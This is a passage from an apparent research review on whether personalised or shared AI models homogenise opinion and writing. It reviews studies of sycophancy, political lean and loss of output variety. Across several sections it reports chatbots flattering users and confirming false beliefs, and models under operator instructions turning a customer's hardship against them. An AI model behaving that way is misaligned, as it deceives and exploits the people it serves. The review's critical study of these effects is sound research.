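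Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users showed regret about what they had done. User ratings were therefore a poor way to detect problems that users hadn't noticed.

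The ratings are limited evidence, because only some users leave them and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging answer. Still, they show why training on approval is risky. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest, from up to 32 candidates, barely changed how common such answers were, so on these prompts the reward model was neither making the problem worse nor correcting it.

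This is the best published evidence of harm in a deployed chatbot, but it isn't evidence that anyone used profiles to exploit users. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't compare users with and without memory. Anthropic also had no evident gain from a user's ruined relationship, apart from a positive rating. The findings fit concerns about sycophancy better than concerns about an operator deliberately manipulating users, and sycophancy affects aggregated models too.

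### Why exploitation would be hard to see

A user sees only the answers they receive. If ChatGPT recommended a poor loan to the borrower because of her debts, she couldn't tell, since she wouldn't see what it recommended to someone without debts. She also can't see the operator's instructions, which in the airline tests made models use a customer's hardship against them.

Donated chat histories help, but they contain too few comparable conversations with severely vulnerable users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how researchers obtained the histories of 300 users through GDPR requests. Dash and colleagues took their sample from this collection. If severely vulnerable users are as common on ChatGPT as on Claude, only three or four of the 1,058 conversations in which Dash and colleagues found memory notes would involve such a user. Zaman and Hoque's much larger collection would include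 about 600 such conversations, but they would cover so many subjects that few would be comparable. People who are ashamed of their chats may also be less willing to donate them.

Auditors could run much better tests with full access to a company's logs. For each answer, the company could recover the profile and instructions the model had received. Auditors could then put the same question to the same model with the profile removed, or with only the user's debts removed, and check whether the recommendation changed in a way that made the operator more money. Researchers already do this with invented profiles, but using real ones would show how often the problem arises in practice.

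The logs would also contain natural experiments. OpenAI gave its new memory system to paying users in the United States first and to other users over the following weeks. By comparing how each group's behaviour changed over that period, the company could estimate whether the richer profile led people to disclose more, return more often or click on more adverts. A random delay would have allowed a more reliable estimate, because the groups differ in other ways.

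Even complete chat logs wouldn't show whether a borrower took the loan and later struggled to repay it. Advertising systems are starting to record some of what happens after a chat. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can send sales data back to OpenAI, and the company is exploring experiments that compare regions to measure how many purchases its adverts cause. The same experiments could show whether adverts have a larger effect on people in financial trouble, and whether those people later ask ChatGPT how to get their money back.

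## Controlled experiments: does a shared model make people more alike?

In one experiment, people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays on a contested question. Gârbacea cites this as evidence that shared models make people more alike, reporting that essays were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral after "prolonged model exposure", and takes it to suggest that aggregated training suppresses diversity of viewpoint. But the participants wrote their essays in one sitting, so their exposure was not prolonged, and the experiment did not test aggregated training or anyone's opinions.

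### Does money lead to happiness?

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with the option of using GPT-4o mini however they liked. About 27 of the 55 were heavy users, who had it generate at least 40% of their text. The other 28 used it mostly for information or advice, and 12 of them wouldn't let it write any of the essay.

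GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays were neutral without a model, about 51 in 100 would be neutral with heavy use.

The heavy users' essays also resembled one another. The researchers used software that places texts with similar meanings close together on a map, and these essays formed a tight cluster away from the rest. The light users' essays were spread out much like those written without a model. The heavy users' essays contained half as many pronouns as those written without a model and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without a model.

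Abdulhai and colleagues randomised access to the model, but people chose how much to use it. Those who handed over most of the writing may have had no firm view on money and happiness, and might have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users wrote neutral essays no more often than the people writing alone, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%. If the heavy users were simply the people without strong views, the light users should have written fewer neutral essays than the people writing alone, and the overall increase would shrink or disappear.

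An essay can also differ from its writer's opinion. Someone convinced that money brings happiness might submit a balanced essay because it took two minutes. The researchers conclude that the generated essays failed to convey what users really thought, which implies that the users still disagreed with one another. Such essays could nonetheless harm public debate, since readers would see less disagreement than there was. But the questionnaires asked about writing and AI rather than money, so they can't show whether anyone's view of money had changed.

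### Edits that go the same way

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested what models do to finished drafts, so the results did not depend on how much people chose to use the models. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

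The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in different ways. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in much the same direction, into a part of the map where there were no human essays. The models' versions tended to favour self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. When Anthropic's model was asked only to correct the grammar, it swapped the two, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits but America still wasn't ready.

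Abdulhai and colleagues say that even minimal edits caused large shifts in meaning, but their instruction for "minimal" edits told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. When asked only to correct grammar, without the expert's comments, the models from Google and OpenAI changed the essays much less. By one measure, the "minimal" edits moved the essays about nine times as far as the grammar corrections did for Google's model, and about five times as far for OpenAI's. People who ask for a proofread therefore probably lose much less of their own meaning than people who ask for a rewrite.

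The models produced more neutral essays about money, but more favourable ones about self-driving cars. A preference among raters for compromise could explain the first result more easily than the second.

The researchers also examined peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. Among 9,000 papers that had one human and one AI-generated review, the AI-generated reviews averaged a score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. The gap is 0.3 points, not the "full point" in the abstract. AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, while human reviewers were 58% more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but reviewers who use AI against the rules may also judge papers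 differently from those who don't.

### Is preference training to blame?

All the models in these tests had already been through preference training. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training for broad approval could make text more emotional and more analytical, because such text convinces most people. Testing this possibility requires a comparison with a model that hasn't had the training.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 short argumentative essays. The writers worked alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

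Only InstructGPT made the essays clearly more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the main points of two essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Under one method of grouping similar points, 94% of points were distinct in essays written alone, compared with 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. The sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before, so the increase in similarity came mainly from the model's suggestions.

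This is better evidence for Gârbacea's view than the experiment she cites, but it still doesn't isolate averaging as the cause. InstructGPT had also learned from example answers, and training on a single person's ratings might narrow a model's suggestions just as much. A direct test would compare a model tuned to pooled ratings with versions of the same model tuned to each writer's own ratings, like those in PRISM-X. The models also date from 2023, and companies have since changed their training methods.

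### Earlier experiments and newer models

Interest in this question grew partly out of research on biased writing assistants. According to Padmakumar and He, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) showed that a model set up to promote one view, such as that social media is good for society, could change the opinions people expressed in their writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024) then studied short stories and found, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found the same convergence when people brainstormed with a model, although each person felt more productive.

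When AI makes texts more alike, it changes some people's writing more than others'. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who showed that AI suggestions move writing from different cultures towards Western styles. An Indian writer could lose much more of their own style than an American whose style already resembles the model's.

The effect persists with newer models. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with GPT-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with both. The assistants gave feedback of at most 50 words at a time and were told to offer suggestions rather than solutions. Even so, the ideas of people with one assistant were slightly more alike than those of people writing alone (0.748 against 0.735, where 1 means identical). Their essays also scored about a third of a point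 higher for quality on a five-point scale.

With two assistants, the similarity was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. Each assistant had its own role. In argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other checked the logic and evidence. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance, and it's unclear whether the two roles or the two models preserved the variety. But if the result holds up, developers could reduce homogenisation without knowing anything about their users. People with two assistants also felt more overwhelmed, and one participant complained that the suggestions popping up were distracting.

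Wording and ideas can also change separately. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that people working in their native language produced more varied ideas. This advantage was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included AI-polished explanations. The paper recommends that people come up with the ideas and let AI refine the wording.

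People's writing style can become more uniform even when they edit the AI's drafts, and they may not notice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts for tasks where their personal style mattered to them. The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own, and less varied than text people wrote unaided. But participants often thought the result represented their style.

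### A flattering chatbot that brought people together

Decisions are closer than essays to what critics of homogenisation care about. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked about 1,500 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund or what somebody's tax bill would be. People first said which way they were leaning. They were randomly assigned to make their final choice either immediately or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, with instructions meant to make it behave like an ordinary consumer product.

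The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further towards whatever they already favoured, and so push opposing groups apart.

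Talking to the chatbot moved the opposing groups closer together. Without it, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the size of the effect didn't clearly depend on whether a task was moral or had a right answer. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

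Flattery reduced this convergence. In another condition, the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of its considerations then supported that leaning. The gap between the groups shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot apparently narrowed the gap because it also mentioned things people had overlooked, which outweighed its flattery. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, although participants in PRISM-X rated sycophantic conversations higher. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as people want.

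The chatbot knew which way people were leaning but had no profile of them. In the tests with simulated users, profiles often made models more sycophantic, so a personalised chatbot might behave more like the second version and reduce disagreement less. The tasks may also have made people easier to influence, since most participants had probably never thought about these problems and were not very attached to their first answer. Conlon and Schwardmann mention a study by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues.

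### Better judgement or less variety?

A supporter of AI advice could say the chatbot corrected one-sided first impressions, while a critic of shared models could call the same result homogenisation, because people who had disagreed now disagreed less.

The improvement in accuracy is evidence for the supporter's view, but it isn't conclusive. As in the example based on Condorcet's jury theorem, relying on one model can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate, because people's errors no longer cancel out. Conlon and Schwardmann measured individuals' errors. Comparing these with the error of the average answer would show whether people had moved towards the truth or towards a shared mistake.

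Most of the 30 tasks have no right answer. For these, researchers could measure people's values separately, some weeks earlier, and test whether the chatbot makes their choices fit those values better. Cautious people, for example, should generally invest less in a risky fund than bold people. If the advice improves people's judgement, their investments should match their attitudes to risk more closely, even if there are fewer extreme choices, whereas if it homogenises them, cautious and bold people should invest more alike. Participants felt more certain of their choices after talking to the chatbot, but a persuasive adviser could produce that feeling whether or not the advice suited them.

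The gap between the two groups also doesn't measure overall variety, as Conlon and Schwardmann note in a footnote. If equal numbers of people leaned each way and choices within each group stayed as varied as before, the smaller gap would reduce the standard deviation of everyone's choices by only about 5%. If choices within each group became about 7% more spread out, overall variety wouldn't fall. To tell whether people became more alike, researchers would have to compare the full spread of choices with and without the chatbot.

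### Opinions after reading a summary

A shared model can also influence opinions when it is only supposed to inform. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

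The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summaries. It rose to 3.67 when the researchers asked for a liberal slant, so the summaries written without that request had about half the effect. Summaries with a conservative slant lowered it to 3.36.

A tenth of a point is a small change, and the effect of the ordinary summaries wasn't clear within the separate groups of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The experiment also compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. But it measured opinions directly, and the model had no information about its readers, so it shows that a shared default can influence people without profiling them.

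Shu and colleagues compared average opinions rather than how much opinions varied, so the experiment doesn't show that people became more alike. If everyone became slightly more liberal by the same amount, they would disagree just as much as before. When a public gets its history from one model, the greater risk may be that everyone's views shift in the same direction at once.

### Comparing personalised and shared models

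No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a personalised or a shared chatbot and measured how varied their opinions became. Such an experiment would also need a group with no chatbot, because a personalised model might still reduce variety, even if less than a shared one does.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) offers some related evidence on writing. It describes personalised writing suggestions that reflected samples of the user's style, and unpersonalised ones that used stock words like "leverage" and standard closing sentences. Personalised suggestions might therefore keep people's styles more varied, though they could still offer everyone the same ideas.

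In a simulation, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that a measure of variety between authors fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 without personalisation, but recovered to 0.171 with full personalisation. This result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions, because the fully personalised models steered authors towards individual styles that were designed to be as varied as their original ones. Real personalised models also have the tendencies of the underlying model.

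In the closest experiment, which concerns people's tastes, *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents that choose on someone's behalf. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised one was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Compared with a random choice between the same pages, both agents favoured popular pages. This made people's selections less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one.

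However, the personalised agent narrowed each person's range of interests more, reducing the variety of topics by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. Personalisation can keep people different from one another while making each of them more predictable. The narrowing fits the PRISK tests, in which profiles made models leave out options that would have been useful to the user.

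In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents also made selections for them. The generic agent knew nothing about the people, so it isn't surprising that its selections were much less distinctive than theirs, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalised agent, which had a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, made selections that were more distinctive than people's own but had a narrower psychological range. Most versions of the personalised agent didn't reliably make unusual selections for people with unusual tastes.

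Matz and colleagues measured distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items were. If every personalised agent chose the same obscure film, each choice would still count as distinctive, so the measure is only a rough guide to how much people differ from one another.

The second study also randomly varied whether people choosing for themselves saw the items in a random order, an order set by a generic version of ChatGPT or one set by a personalised version. Everybody could still browse the whole list. People's choices were about equally distinctive and varied in all three conditions, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders. The large differences between generic and personalised AI appeared only when agents chose the items.

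## Comparisons of model answers and public text

Experiments on people usually cover one task and a few hundred or thousand participants. Comparing texts is cheaper, so researchers can put the same question to dozens of models thousands of times, or count words across years of news articles.

### Whose opinions models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys to nine models, and compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of the public, and of 60 demographic groups, who chose it. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for near misses. If everybody answered "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that always chose the next step down would score 0.67, and one that always chose the last step, "not at all",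 would score 0.

OpenAI's davinci, an early model without preference training, scored 0.772 for how closely its answers matched those of very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. Tuning moved the model away from both groups, but further from conservatives. It also sometimes removed almost all disagreement from the answers. For example, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Every model represented Mormons, widowed people and people over 65 poorly.

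A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from its answers to ordinary questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore took politically charged questions from Reddit and had 7,434 Americans rate five recent models' answers on 20 issues. On average, the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from the liberal side, but Grok's did not. The lean varied by issue, and most of the models leaned conservative on a few issues.

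Strong positions on different topics can also cancel out in an average. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models vote on the same bills as members of Congress. On ordinary party politics, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually link to civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

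Newer models don't necessarily simulate the public more accurately. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer eight survey questions as 640 personas. Across the models, the share choosing a given answer differed from the real share by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. The average was 31 points for GPT-6-sol and 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. A 30-point gap would arise if, for example, 80% of the simulated citizens supported a policy that 50% of real people support.

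But a shared default doesn't have to take sides. Stray and colleagues also tested answers with one short paragraph for each side. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than for answers written entirely from people's own side. That weakens the case for letting a personalised model agree with its user on politics, since giving everyone the same balanced answer lowers approval only a little.

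### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of how similar models' answers are. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a motto or a product description, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. Software then scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

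When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. The similarity was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from companies in China and the United States. Both models used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe a phone case.

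These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. They acknowledge in the current version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison by using pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Models therefore repeat themselves two to three times as often as this baseline would suggest, a real effect but much smaller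 than the original comparison implied.

The most famous example also looked different on closer inspection. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 answers from the original project, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest used many different comparisons. The answers were thus more concentrated than two groups of similar size would be, but the models do produce alternatives. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

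Neither paper includes a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of human writers might often make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI and left them out.

### Training text or preference training?

A model could give narrow answers because the text it learned from was narrow, or because later training removed variety. Researchers can separate these two causes by comparing a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the finished version.

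Training text seems to have a large influence on which way a model leans politically. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the data behind three families of open models. In the text used to train the base models, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In the later training data, which was available only for Olmo 3, the ratio was 4.5 or 6.3 to 1, though less of that data was political. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and in the models had an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove that the data caused the models' stances.

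Most of the loss of variety happens after pretraining. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of training. At every stage, they collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In this table, the base model's variety is set to 100.

| Version | Change from example answers | Change from preference training | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
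|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The reinforcement learning in the table mostly rewarded answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Preference training accounts for 23 of the 66 points that Instruct lost and hardly any of Think's loss. The largest drop came when Think was trained to imitate example answers written entirely by two other AI models. On prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained some variety from a broader set of examples before preference training reduced it again.

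These results don't fit the simple explanation that averaging human raters makes models bland. Some of the preference data for Instruct came from a GPT model's judgements rather than people's. Part of the lost variety is an improvement, because it comes from models no longer making varied mistakes. In one programming task, 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers.

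Preference training reduces variety more in other models. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had five open models write stories and found less variety in the finished version of each. Preference training caused the largest drop in the two older Olmo models whose intermediate versions they could test. The share of the loss due to preference training therefore depends on the model and its data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for the data they should match, and that training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

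Variety in models' answers matters most here if it resembles the variety among people. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their finished versions answer 59 economic questions as members of the American public. Between 25% and 27% of the base models' answers would have to change to match the real answers, compared with 37% to 46% for the finished models. By this measure, the base models did no better than choosing every option equally often, although their errors were closer to the right answers. Much of the mismatch therefore existed before the later training, which increased it.

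The finished models also made differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, look about twice as large as they are. This supports Hackenburg and Margetts's suspicion that GPT-4 wrote its tailored messages for stereotypes. Yet when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentages directly, the finished models were mostly more accurate than the base ones. The finished models contain information about the range of opinion that is missing from their answers when they respond as one person.

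### Chatbots and the political centre

On 28 March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch argued in the Financial Times that AI may draw people away from political extremes, unlike social media. According to the news site Hvylya, he had popular chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. Half the users had no stated political background, and half had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs. He matched users to chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

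According to an extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered conversations towards the centre-left, while Grok steered them towards the centre-right. On average, all four moved hardliners on both sides towards the centre, even when they had information about the user's political leaning.

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, attacked the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch didn't measure a change of mind but calculated one:

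new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position.

Burn-Murdoch cited the *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues to support this weighting. Rosen-Birch objected that the study tested models trying to persuade people and didn't justify a general 20% shift. He also argued that simulated users are unproven substitutes for people, and that the analysis ignored sycophancy.

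The first objection is sound. Suppose opinions run from −10 to 10, two hardliners start at −9 and 9, and a chatbot takes the position −1 with both. The formula moves them to −7.4 and 7, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth. The gap would shrink by the same fraction whatever position the chatbot took, as long as it took the same one with both users. The chosen weight therefore determines how much the users converge.

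Burn-Murdoch's analysis measured how far chatbots adapt their position to the user, so Rosen-Birch was wrong to say that it ignored sycophancy. If the chatbot agreed completely with each hardliner, the formula would leave the gap between them unchanged. If it moved halfway towards each of them, the gap would shrink by a tenth. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots still pulled users towards the centre when they had information about the user's politics, which is evidence that they didn't simply agree. The doubts about simulated users also matter less because the formula determined how far opinions moved. But real partisans may argue harder than simulated ones, and a chatbot may give way over months.

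Experiments with people make some convergence plausible. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also brought opposing groups closer, though on everyday decisions rather than party politics. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot that was meant only to inform them. These voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its preferences. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that chatbots reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one randomised experiment and that the effect lasted a month, but these chatbots were meant to persuade.

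A few people could also become more extreme even if the average pull is towards the centre. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasted reports of "AI psychosis" with Burn-Murdoch's argument. In some of the Claude transcripts that Sharma and colleagues studied, the model had confirmed users' false beliefs.

Burn-Murdoch welcomes the convergence of opinion that Gârbacea calls manipulation. Fewer extreme opinions may be good for a democracy, but people would also end up closer to the positions that a few companies' training happened to produce.

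### Traces in public language

If people absorb the style of chatbots, that style should appear in what they publish. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. In each language, it tracked 20 words that AI models overuse and a matched set of ordinary words. The AI-typical words became 15.1% more common on average, while the matched words became 4.5% less common. The increase was 70.8% in German and 88.9% in Romanian, but the AI-typical words became rarer in eight of the 34 languages.

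Speech is more informative than news articles, which can't show whether journalists have changed how they write or have let a chatbot write for them. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined unscripted conversation in popular American podcasts about science and technology, leaving out 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. It tracked 34 words, such as "delve", that had become much more common in writing and are unusual in casual talk. It reports traces of AI-associated language in speech. Podcast hosts who cover technology are probably among the people most exposed to chatbots, so they may not be typical.

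Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani make a broader argument in their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They divide the possible loss into three parts:

- **Language.** They cite research showing that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that AI text hides clues to its author's personality and background. AI-written college essays resemble those of affluent applicants.
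- **Perspective.** Models tend to express the assumptions of rich Western countries. When told to speak for another group, they often give its average view or an outsider's stereotype of it.
- **Reasoning.** Models learn to solve problems in explicit, linear steps, which may discourage people from using intuition or loose association.

The evidence is strongest for language and weakest for reasoning, where the review mostly describes a risk. Its explanation relies too heavily on word prediction, which it says favours common continuations. If 60% of writers compare time to a river, a model that learned this perfectly and sampled from what it had learned would do so 60% of the time. Prediction alone needn't exaggerate the majority, and the tests on Olmo 3 suggest that most of the narrowing comes later. The review is more convincing about feedback, since people who adopt a model's phrases may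 pass them on to others and into the text that trains later models.

Writers can copy a word without adopting a view, and the word's spread doesn't show that texts have become more alike. If the share of articles containing it rises from 1% to 2%, the chance that two random articles differ in whether they use it rises from about 2% to 4%. Researchers have to measure variety directly to show homogenisation, as some of the studies in the review did.

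Other causes also operate. The spread of AI, for instance, gives journalists new things to write about. Matched words help to rule out a general change in vocabulary, but not a fashion for formal words that began elsewhere. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that global communication was reducing variety in language and thought before chatbots arrived. A fall in variety since 2022 may continue that older trend, and would be evidence of an effect of AI only if it were faster than the trend predicts.

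### Other models, open weights and better prompts

Using several companies' models restores only some of the variety. The similarity scores between models were almost as high as those within one model, but each model's answers still have their own patterns. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer. Shared sources of training text may explain part of the overlap. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances in four large collections of training text had an average correlation of 0.96, even though they had chosen model families whose data didn't overlap.

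Grok offers a political alternative to the other large chatbots. If conservatives used Grok and liberals used GPT, the two groups would converge less with each other, but people within each group would still become more alike.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, don't give more varied answers by default. Across 43 such models, 90% of answers mentioned a river, compared with 80% across 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, though the wording of the request also differed slightly. Open weights do let people restore variety themselves. Peeperkorn and colleagues used a base model to guide the finished version's choice of words, which usually made stories more varied without making them worse. Using the base model alone seems to lower quality, since a judging model rated the finished Olmo 3 models' stories higher in more than 97% of comparisons.

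Most users can only change their prompt. Santurkar and colleagues found that asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group modestly improved how well it represented that group's views, but every group they had identified as poorly represented remained so. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that finished models wrote much less varied stories than their base versions, even when prompts asked them to brainstorm or give several different answers.

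Rewording the prompt can still make the most common idea less dominant. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the share of answers too unclear to classify roughly doubled. Developers could add such instructions automatically, but about a third of the classifiable answers would still express the same idea.

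## Limits on personalisation: proposals, rules and evidence that they work

Changing the prompt makes a shared model's answers only a little more varied. Gârbacea instead proposes letting the model adapt to each person within limits, an approach she calls bounded personalisation. Her reply to the charge of manipulation depends on those limits, so it matters where they lie and whether anyone can enforce them.

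### What may vary, and who decides

Gârbacea sorts a model's behaviour into three groups. Style, tone, length, format and technical level may adapt freely. Personalisation needs safeguards when it involves value-laden topics, sensitive content, emotionally charged situations or vulnerable people, and these safeguards include letting users see and override what the model has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people should stay the same for every user.

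Gârbacea justifies these lines by arguing that behaviour may vary if it mainly affects the user, but not if it affects other people. Her list doesn't quite follow from that principle. A false answer about a loan mainly harms the borrower who asked, yet she rightly wants accuracy for everyone. Tone, which she lets vary, can affect other people, as when a sympathetic chatbot encourages one side of a family quarrel. A better dividing line might be whether the change makes it harder for the user to judge the answer.

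The second group raises the same problem as OpenAI's safeguards for adverts, because a system that recognises vulnerable people to protect them could also help an operator exploit them.

While Gârbacea asks what may vary, Kirk and colleagues asked in 2024 who should decide. In their scheme, the law sets the outer limit by prohibiting content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Within that limit, each organisation sets its own bounds, guided by its ethics, its community's norms or its profits. Users choose within those bounds, and nobody can override a limit set at a higher level. Their 2023 version also distinguishes restrictions from requirements, which are things a model must do, such as present several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal.

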